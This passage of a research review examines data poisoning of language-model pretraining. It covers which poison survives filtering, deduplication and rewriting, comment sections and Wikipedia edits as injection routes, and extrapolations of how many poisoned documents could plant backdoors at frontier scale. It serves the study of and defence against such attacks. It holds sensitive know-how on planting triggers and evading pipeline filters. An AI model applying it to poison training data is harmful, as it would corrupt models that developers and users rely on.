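Some developers filter more strictly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company JD.com prepared 20.7 trillion tokens for a model with 48 billion parameters. A classifier looked for prohibited content, and a small model deleted advertisements and boilerplate line by line. Another model scored each document on qualities such as factual accuracy, coherence and safety, and the team kept only those with high overall scores.

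Other developers reuse public datasets and rely on the makers' filters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took most of its web text from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu's makers filtered pages with rules, removed near-copies, then scored pages for educational value, and *OPEN-1B* kept only the roughly 25% with the highest scores. But it did not remove duplicates between the two datasets, so a page in both could appear twice.

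Some pipelines also use perplexity to find bad text. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes one that scores documents with a 600-million-parameter model. Such a filter should easily catch the gibberish documents used in poisoning experiments. If the scoring model gives ordinary text a perplexity of 20 and random tokens a perplexity of 50,000, about the size of a typical vocabulary, then a document that is half random tokens would score √(20 × 50,000) = 1,000, because perplexity is a geometric average.

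Zhang and colleagues did not test whether filters would catch their poison, but they expected perplexity filters to catch some of the gibberish and toxicity filters to catch some of the harmful answers. They thought repeated prompts and biased comparisons would get past most filters because both are ordinary English.

Developers often trust some sources more than the rest of the web. The developers of the first OLMo models, for example, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity, and it made up 4.3% of their data. An attacker could modify an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, so Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset this way. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, for which the same calculation gives about 0.003%.

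That is a hundredfold drop in the poison rate, but it would still leave about 160 million poison tokens, nearly 400 times the number in Souly's 250 documents. The Olmo 3 team's copy of Wikipedia also dates from March 2023, so later edits could not have reached the model through it.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for text that outsiders add to the comment sections of web pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text got through the earlier stages:

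P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they simulated the attack on stored copies of the pages, replacing existing comments with question-and-answer poison texts that averaged 37.5 words. The extraction tool that the Olmo 3 team uses kept 71.9% of the poison texts.

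The last number, 5.5%, is the share of pages that passed all three filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. The first two together passed 12% of these pages, close to the 15% they passed in the full Olmo 3 crawl.

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues conclude that replacing the comments with poison made no significant difference.

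Document-level deduplication also made no difference. It looks for near-copies by comparing the short phrases in two documents:

similarity = number of phrases in both documents / number of phrases in either

JD.com's pipeline compares seven-word phrases and treats documents as near-copies if their similarity is at least 90%. Two otherwise different 1,000-word pages that contain the same 37-word comment would share 31 of 1,957 phrases, a similarity of 1.6%.

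The 0.13% is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. For text already in a comment section, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo 3 documents. But an attacker would have to add text to every comment section in the crawl to reach 0.13% of its pages.

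The estimate could be too high. Many sites have protections against automated comments that a stored page does not show, and the paper finds that at most 23% of pages with comments accept them from people without an account. The 3.4% is also uncertain. An appendix reports 372,883 pages with comments in half as many crawl files as the main estimate used, but in that many files 3.4% corresponds to only about 6,200 pages. The paper does not explain the difference.

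The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the repetition of highly rated pages. Graf and colleagues tested one open pipeline and note that commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. A line-by-line filter like JD.com's might remove many comments from pages it keeps.

The method can also rule out a route for poison. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements sat in separate frames that the text extraction could not read, and none of the text it could read came from advertisers.

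### What rewriting destroys

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to each of Zhang's four kinds of poison. They inserted each kind into 257 to 310 pages that had already passed the filters, and split the pages into passages of up to 225 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each passage in the style of Wikipedia. The table compares the share of each poison that survived with what is known about how much of it is needed to poison a model.

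| Planted behaviour | Survived rewriting | Least poison shown to work in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 250 documents |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens; lower rates not tested |
| Harmful compliance after a trigger | 6.7% | None; it failed at 0.1% |
| Preference for one product, without a trigger | 65.3% | No clear threshold; the effect grows with the dose |

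The 1% figures come from about three documents each. For harmful compliance, the table gives the share of pages where the trigger survived. The harmful answer survived in 70.0% of pages, so rewriting mostly removed the link between trigger and answer. A safety filter could still look for the remaining harmful text, but without the trigger that text would not create a backdoor. Triggers that occur in ordinary text, such as the one Hu and colleagues used, might survive much better.

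Rewriting protects a model only if it replaces the original text. The Olmo 3 team pretrained on natural text and used rewritten text only in midtraining, so gibberish that got past the filters would still reach the model in its original form. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists synthetic data as a source alongside web crawls. When rewritten text is added to the originals, a poisoned claim that survives rewriting appears in the training data more often than it would have without rewriting.

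Rewritten text also tends to appear late in training, when planted text may have the strongest effect. JD.com's team raised the share of synthetic data above 60% in midtraining. Some of its synthetic data is web pages rewritten as questions and answers, a format closer to how users will query the model. No one has tested whether false claims survive this conversion as often as they survive paraphrasing.

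### Why 0.13% cannot be combined with 250 documents

If an attacker needs 250 documents in the training data and each page has a 0.13% chance of being included, it would take about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues make a similar calculation and estimate between 100,000 and a million pages, allowing for a lower inclusion probability than they measured. However, the 250-document figure and the 0.13% chance apply to different poisons.

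The threshold of 250 comes from tests with gibberish, while the 0.13% comes from tests with short, fluent questions and answers. Graf and colleagues did not measure how often pages with gibberish pass the filters, because in the rewriting test they added the gibberish to pages that had already passed. If the developer also replaced all web text with paraphrases, 1.2% of the gibberish would survive, and the same calculation would give about 15 million pages.

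For false claims, 190,000 pages is not a meaningful estimate either, because it is not known whether 250 documents are enough to plant a preference. Graf's largest model trained on roughly 10,000 short poison texts at the lowest poisoning rate tested, and SFT removed most of the resulting preference.

The comments are also shorter than Souly's documents. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so it would take 8,400 comments to match the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. At 0.13%, that would take about 6 million pages. This correction is needed only if the number of poisoned tokens matters rather than the number of poisoned documents, which remains an open question.

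To get a consistent estimate, researchers could put one set of poison texts into raw web pages, run the whole pipeline, and pretrain small models on the output. Graf and colleagues had most of what this experiment needs, but they instead trained their models on amounts of poison they chose themselves.

### Forty texts, thousands of copies

Graf and colleagues filled each run's poison budget by repeating the same 40 short question-and-answer texts about one pair of products. If each text has about 50 tokens, we can estimate how many times it was repeated.

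| Model | Poison rate | Poison tokens | Copies of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 26,000 | 13 |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 1,300 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 520,000 | 260 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 52 million | 26,000 |

Zhang's biased comparisons were more varied but still repetitive. The 100 pairs with 40 training questions each make 4,000 conversations. At about 50 tokens each, every conversation would have to appear some 500 times to fill a budget of 100 million tokens. Dolma's paragraph-level deduplication could have removed most of these copies. If it left one copy of each conversation in each of the five chat templates, about a million tokens would remain, and the poison rate would be 0.001% instead of 0.1%.

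Finer deduplication would remove more poison in some pipelines than in others. The Olmo 3 team removed only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, and Graf's texts are roughly 225 bytes long, so this step would probably have left them in place. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that finds repeated strings of any length at any position and can keep a single copy of each. If only one copy of each of Graf's 40 texts remained, a model would be trained on about 2,000 poison tokens, a thirteenth of the smallest dose in Graf's experiments.

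Developers disagree on how far to take deduplication. *Decouple Searching from Training* applies it across its whole web corpus, but notes an argument from the makers of FineWeb that this can remove many good texts. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares document-level deduplication with finer methods by training models on about 295 billion tokens each and testing their general abilities. Researchers could add poison to the source text and count how much each method removes, without training a model.

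Deduplication does little against Zhang's or Souly's gibberish, because every document has a different random string, but perplexity filters and rewriting can remove it. Some claims survive rewriting, and deduplication can remove those if they are repeated word for word. An attacker could vary the wording, so the copies in these experiments may make the attack look easier to stop than it is. Varied wording might also strengthen the poison, as paraphrasing did for some facts in the Hubble models. A more realistic test would use thousands of differently worded claims that each appear once.

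### Poison that never shows the behaviour

A text filter can look for a trigger, a harmful answer or a false claim only if the poison contains one. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. They wanted the owner of a dataset to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on it. The model learns to answer a secret prompt of random tokens with a secret random response, although the poison texts share no phrase with either.

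Very different texts can change a model's parameters in similar ways, and the method relies on this. Bouaziz and colleagues took a model pretrained on clean data and calculated how training on the secret would change its parameters. They then searched for other texts that would change them in nearly the same direction, and made 64 texts of 256 tokens for each secret. They scattered copies of these texts through the data for new models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens.

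The researchers checked for the secret by testing whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the poison would have a 0.04% chance of this for each token. With poison making up 0.003% of the training tokens, the score was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Fine-tuning on another billion clean tokens did not change these scores.

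Checking whether secret tokens are among a model's top guesses gives much stronger evidence that the model trained on the data than that the behaviour would appear in use. If 5 of 20 secret tokens are among the model's top 20 guesses, the probability of this happening by chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, but the model would still be unlikely to write out the whole response.

The amount of poison mattered more than its share here too. Bouaziz and colleagues kept the poison at about 120,000 tokens for the 360-million-parameter model while increasing the corpus from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens. The scores were 25%, 25% and 20%. The test covered only one secret and a fourfold range of corpus sizes, but it suggests that the pattern Souly and colleagues found is not limited to poison that states the behaviour directly.

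Existing filters would probably catch these particular texts. They are jumbles of words, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues report an average perplexity of 8.6, but this is probably the logarithm of the perplexity, since a perplexity of 8.6 would be normal for fluent writing. If so, the perplexity is about 5,400, and a perplexity filter would catch the texts as well. Bouaziz and colleagues left making the texts look natural to future work.

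If someone did manage it, developers could not find the poison by searching for the planted behaviour. Researchers also could not tell whether it had survived rewriting by checking for a trigger or claim, as Graf and colleagues did. They would have to train a model on the cleaned data and test it with the secret prompt.

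## How far can the measured trends be extended to trillions of tokens?

Filtering and rewriting affect how much poison a model trains on. How much poison is needed to change the model is a separate question. Researchers have varied the number of poison documents only in corpora of up to 260 billion tokens. Frontier runs use trillions, so any estimate of the amount needed there extrapolates far beyond the data.

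Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times as large as the biggest one in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A Chinchilla-optimal model for it would have 750 billion parameters and take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Estimating how many documents would plant the gibberish backdoor in such a model requires extrapolating from the smaller experiments.

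### From 250 documents to 14,400

The answer depends on the rule used to extend the trend. All the estimates below start from the 13-billion-parameter model, where poisoning with 250 documents worked.

| Rule | Poison documents in 15 trillion tokens | One poison document per |
|---|---|---|
| Constant count | 250 | 60 billion tokens |
| Count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of corpus size | about 260 | 57 billion tokens |
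| Count grows with the 0.3 power of corpus size | about 840 | 18 billion tokens |
| Constant rate | about 14,400 | 1 billion tokens |

The constant-rate figure is 250 × (15 trillion / 260 billion), or about 14,400. The main series rules out a constant rate within the tested range, so this figure could hold for the larger corpus only if the pattern changed somewhere beyond 260 billion tokens. That is possible, since Wei and colleagues found that memorisation of exact texts depends on how often a text appears relative to corpus size. If that dependence were exactly proportional, a passage memorised from 256 copies in 500 billion tokens would need about 7,700 copies in 15 trillion.

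The 0.3 power is the steepest growth consistent with thresholds between 100 and 250 documents. The requirement might also be falling. If the smallest model needed 250 documents and the largest just over 100, about 30 would be enough at 15 trillion tokens. Even assuming a smooth power law, the main series is therefore consistent with a requirement of anywhere from 30 to 840 documents at that scale.

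These estimates also leave out post-training, whose effect varies with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend from Hu and colleagues.

### The size of the model

Corpus size alone doesn't determine how far the trends can be extended, because developers train models of very different sizes on the same amount of text. The smallest original Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The hypothetical model with 750 billion parameters would get 20 tokens per parameter from the same amount of text.

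If more clean data dilutes the poison and more parameters make a model learn it faster, the number of documents needed grows like

documents needed ∝ Dᵇ / Pᵃ

where D is the number of clean tokens and P the number of parameters. The runs with 600 million and 2 billion parameters limit b. Quadrupling the corpus raised the requirement by less than a factor of 2.5, so b is below about 0.66. The near-constant count in the main series suggests that a and b are about equal, and then only the number of tokens per parameter matters.

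In the most diluted of these runs, a model had 40 tokens per parameter and 250 documents still worked. The upper limit for the 8-billion-parameter model is therefore

250 × (1,875 / 40)^0.66 ≈ 3,200 documents

If dilution has no effect, 250 poisoned documents would be enough for this model too. With the same corpus, poisoning a small model could therefore take over ten times as many documents as poisoning a large one, or the same number. The two answers differ this much because the experiments varied the number of tokens per parameter only fourfold, and this estimate extends that range another 47-fold.

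### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to some of their results using symbolic regression, in which a program builds candidate formulas from basic operations, keeps those that fit best, and varies them. They allowed addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and required an average error below one percentage point. From the formulas that passed, they chose the simplest that included the dataset size n, the number of poison examples β and the attack success rate (ASR).

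| Experiment | Fitted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo | (2/n)^(0.9^β) |
| Resumed Pythia-6.9B | 0.0047^(0.37^β) |

All three have the same shape. With no poison, β is zero, the exponent's size is 1, and the formula gives a small starting rate. Each poison example shrinks the exponent by a fixed percentage, which raises the success rate towards its maximum. For GPT-3.5-turbo trained on 1,000 examples, the success rate starts at 0.2% and reaches 47% after 20 poison examples and 91% after 40.

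Solving the GPT-3.5-turbo formula for β gives the number of poison examples needed:

β = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it hardly affects the number of poison examples needed. For 80% success, the formula gives 32 poison examples among 1,000, 35 among 10,000 and 37 among 100,000. If we apply it, without justification, to a 15-trillion-token corpus of 15 billion documents, it gives 44, only 4% more than for a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Increasing 250 by 4% gives the figure of 260 in the first table.

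However, the formula does not match the experiment it describes. Souly and colleagues report that success passed 80% at 50 to 90 poison examples, roughly twice what the formula gives. Rounding may be the cause, because the formula's 0.9 has only one significant digit. A true value of 0.94 would give 54 to 63 examples, in line with the reported results, while 0.86 would give 22 to 26. The printed formula therefore shows the shape of the trend but is not precise enough to calculate a threshold.

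The Llama formula has a similar problem. It can't give a success rate above 86%, however large β becomes, but a model trained with 100 poison examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

The evidence for log-log growth is also weaker than it looks. In the fits, the dataset size n affects only the starting rate, which is 0.2% for 1,000 examples and 0.002% for 100,000. Confirming a rate of 0.002% would take more than 50,000 test prompts. The selection rule also favoured formulas that included n, so n could have appeared even if its effect was negligible. The fits are good evidence that the amount of clean data matters little in fine-tuning, but weak evidence for any particular rate of growth.

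The Pythia formula does not include n. It fits the experiment only if β counts poisoned batches, although Souly and colleagues define β as the number of poison samples. With β counted in batches, the formula gives 80% success at 3.2 batches, or about 3,300 sequences.

The evidence for leaving out n also covers a narrow range. The three Pythia checkpoints had been trained on between 73 billion and 298 billion tokens before the poison was introduced. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 50 times the upper end of that range, and the model would also be far larger.

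Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas behave alike within the tested range, so adding or removing a few results can lead the program to choose a different one. The permitted operations also affect the result. For these reasons, they describe their findings as scaling trends rather than laws.

### General damage follows a different rule

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage depends on the poison rate ε. Halder and colleagues mixed gibberish or language-switching poison into the data for models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, followed the power law Δ ≈ C × εᵃ.

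The exponent a determines how much a larger corpus reduces the damage. If the number of poison documents stays at 250, going from 260 billion to 15 trillion tokens cuts the poisoning rate 58-fold. That would reduce the damage about 3,300-fold if a is 2, 58-fold if a is 1, and about 8-fold if a is 0.5.

A smooth objective would force a to be 2, as a model with a single parameter x shows. Suppose that its loss on clean text is ½hx², lowest at x = 0. Poison adds a pull of strength g, so training minimises

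(1 − ε) × ½hx² + ε × gx

For small ε, the minimum moves to about x = −εg/h. Putting this back into the clean loss gives an increase of ε²g²/(2h).

The argument assumes that the objective is smooth and that the clean model has settled at a well-defined minimum. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so real training must break one of these conditions. To show how, Halder and colleagues analysed a simple regression problem in which each example carries information about only one of many unknown numbers.

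A few examples in this problem are extreme. An example's size exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is small. They carry useful information, but a learner that uses them at full size also gives extreme poison a lot of influence. The learner therefore caps every example's size at some level τ. Lowering τ reduces the poison's influence but discards more clean information, and the best cap balances the two effects.

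The outcome depends on how much clean data there is for each unknown. If that amount stays fixed while the poison rate shrinks, most unknowns never meet any poison. Those that do have too few clean examples to outweigh it, and leaving out constants, the total damage is

Δ ≈ τ^(−q) + ετ²

If the clean data grows without limit before the poison rate shrinks, every unknown has plenty of clean examples and the poison is averaged away on each:

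Δ ≈ (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

With q = 2, the best cap in the data-poor case is τ = ε^(−1/4), and the damage grows with the square root of ε. In the data-rich case, the best cap is τ = ε^(−1/2), and the damage grows in proportion to ε. For general q, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) in the data-poor case and ε^(2 − 2/q) in the data-rich case. Both cases describe a run with abundant data and very little poison, but their results differ because they take these two limits in different orders.

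Halder and colleagues expect their measured law to hold only while the poison rate stays above the ratio of effective parameters to effective data, and they warn that the curve may change at much lower rates. In a frontier run of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 3 of every 100 million tokens, far below the rates they studied.

The exponent also drifts during training. In the theory, stopping after a limited time acts like the cap, because training settles some directions in the model quickly and others very slowly. The exponent starts near 1 in both small and larger models, then falls in the small ones and rises in the larger ones. An exponent measured on a small model at one checkpoint therefore can't be applied directly to a model with 750 billion parameters. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link from the regression problem to language models is a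 hypothesis.

The scaling plots don't measure whether a backdoor works, because they use only the results on clean text. The poison did contain triggers, and the researchers also evaluated every model on held-out poisoned text. Those results could show whether learning of the trigger depends on the poison count while general damage depends on the poisoning rate.

A developer would not detect a backdoor by measuring a model's general quality. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, their models' average benchmark score stayed within one point of the clean baseline's. The poisoning rate in the 15-trillion-token example is about 36,000 times lower, so even with an exponent of 0.5, the damage would be about 190 times smaller.

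### Testing a forecast before using it

Researchers can check an extrapolation by fitting a rule to the smaller models, predicting the result for the largest, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. In the 72-model experiment, the constant-rate rule fails this test, while a constant count and growth with the 0.3 power both pass.

Attack success rates allow a sharper test. Hu and colleagues trained agents of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so we can use the two smaller sizes to predict the largest. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, we fit a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), against the logarithm of model size. In the last row of the table, we apply the same test to the leaked benchmark questions that Bordt and colleagues studied, fitting a straight line to the advantage at the three smaller sizes.

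| Measurement | Forecast for the largest model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Planted command, everyday trigger, pass@32 | 84% | 92.7% |
| Planted command, rare string, pass@32 | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Advantage on leaked questions, four copies each | 19 points | 15.6 points |

The forecasts for the planted command were too low, and the forecast for the leaked questions was too high. The errors are modest over a roughly twofold increase in model size, and differences between seeds could explain those for the command. But going from 4 billion to 750 billion parameters is a nearly 190-fold increase, over which even a small error in the slope would grow large.

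Hu's trend also can't continue at a fixed corpus size. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, and a model with 750 billion parameters would get 0.13 tokens per parameter from that corpus, far too few to learn language properly. A larger model would need a larger corpus, and Hu's experiments didn't test how the extra data would dilute the poison.

A better experiment would measure the threshold more precisely. Researchers could repeat the main series of Souly and colleagues with 100, 125, 160, 200 and 250 poison documents and three seeds per setting. For all four model sizes, this would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 0.4% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It would determine each threshold to within about 25%, and therefore the growth exponent to within about 0.07. A power-law forecast for 15 trillion tokens would then be uncertain by about a third in either direction, apart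 from the uncertainty in the starting threshold. The forecast is currently uncertain by a factor of more than three.

The held-out model should also have a much larger training corpus than the models used for the fit. Predicting the 13-billion-parameter model from the three smaller ones tests the fit over a less than twofold increase in corpus size. Using only the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters would test it over a 6.5-fold increase, which is still much smaller than the 58-fold increase.

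The Apertus run also used 15 trillion tokens, so we can use it to check the extrapolation at that scale. If its language switch worked with only 100 poisoned documents, the number needed may fall with scale, or switching languages may take fewer poisoned documents than producing gibberish.

### What the small runs have not varied

Even a well-tested trend shows only the effects of the factors varied in the experiments. Frontier runs also differ from the small ones in ways that no published series of poisoned models has varied.

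One document's influence on a training step shrinks as the batch grows. A poison document of 1,680 tokens is about 1/78 of a batch in Halder's experiments and 1/1,250 of a Pythia batch. At Pythia's batch size, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 million steps, which gives developers a reason to use larger batches. If batches were ten times as large, the same document would be 1/12,500 of a batch.

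Each poisoned example has less influence on an update in a larger batch, but the backdoor may not weaken in proportion. Optimisers partly compensate by rescaling their updates, and developers often raise the learning rate for larger batches. Chang and colleagues found that batch size also affects forgetting. Researchers could measure the combined effect by training the same small model at several batch sizes with a fixed number of poisoned examples.

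**Mixture-of-experts models.** Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. If the router sent the trigger to a sub-network that handles little other text, clean training might disturb the backdoor less. If it spread the poison documents across sub-networks, each would have fewer to learn from.

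This design also makes it unclear how to count parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens gives 15 tokens per total parameter, or 300 per active parameter. The first ratio is within the range Souly and colleagues tested, where 250 documents worked, but the second is well outside it, and up to about 950 documents could be needed according to the formula above.

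If a run of 15 trillion tokens consisted of 5 trillion tokens repeated three times, 84 poison documents would give about 250 exposures. Nobody has shown that repeating one document three times teaches a trigger as well as three different documents do. Wei and colleagues' paraphrase models suggest that variety can matter, at least for facts.

Complex behaviours can need far more poison than gibberish does, so the uncertainty about scale matters much more for them. In Hu's experiments, about 500,000 documents planted a command in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 would also be enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the attack would need 75 million documents, or 15 billion tokens of poison.

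According to Hu and colleagues, the most consequential open question is whether persistence follows a known scaling law. For behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, researchers don't yet have a measurement at any size to extrapolate from.
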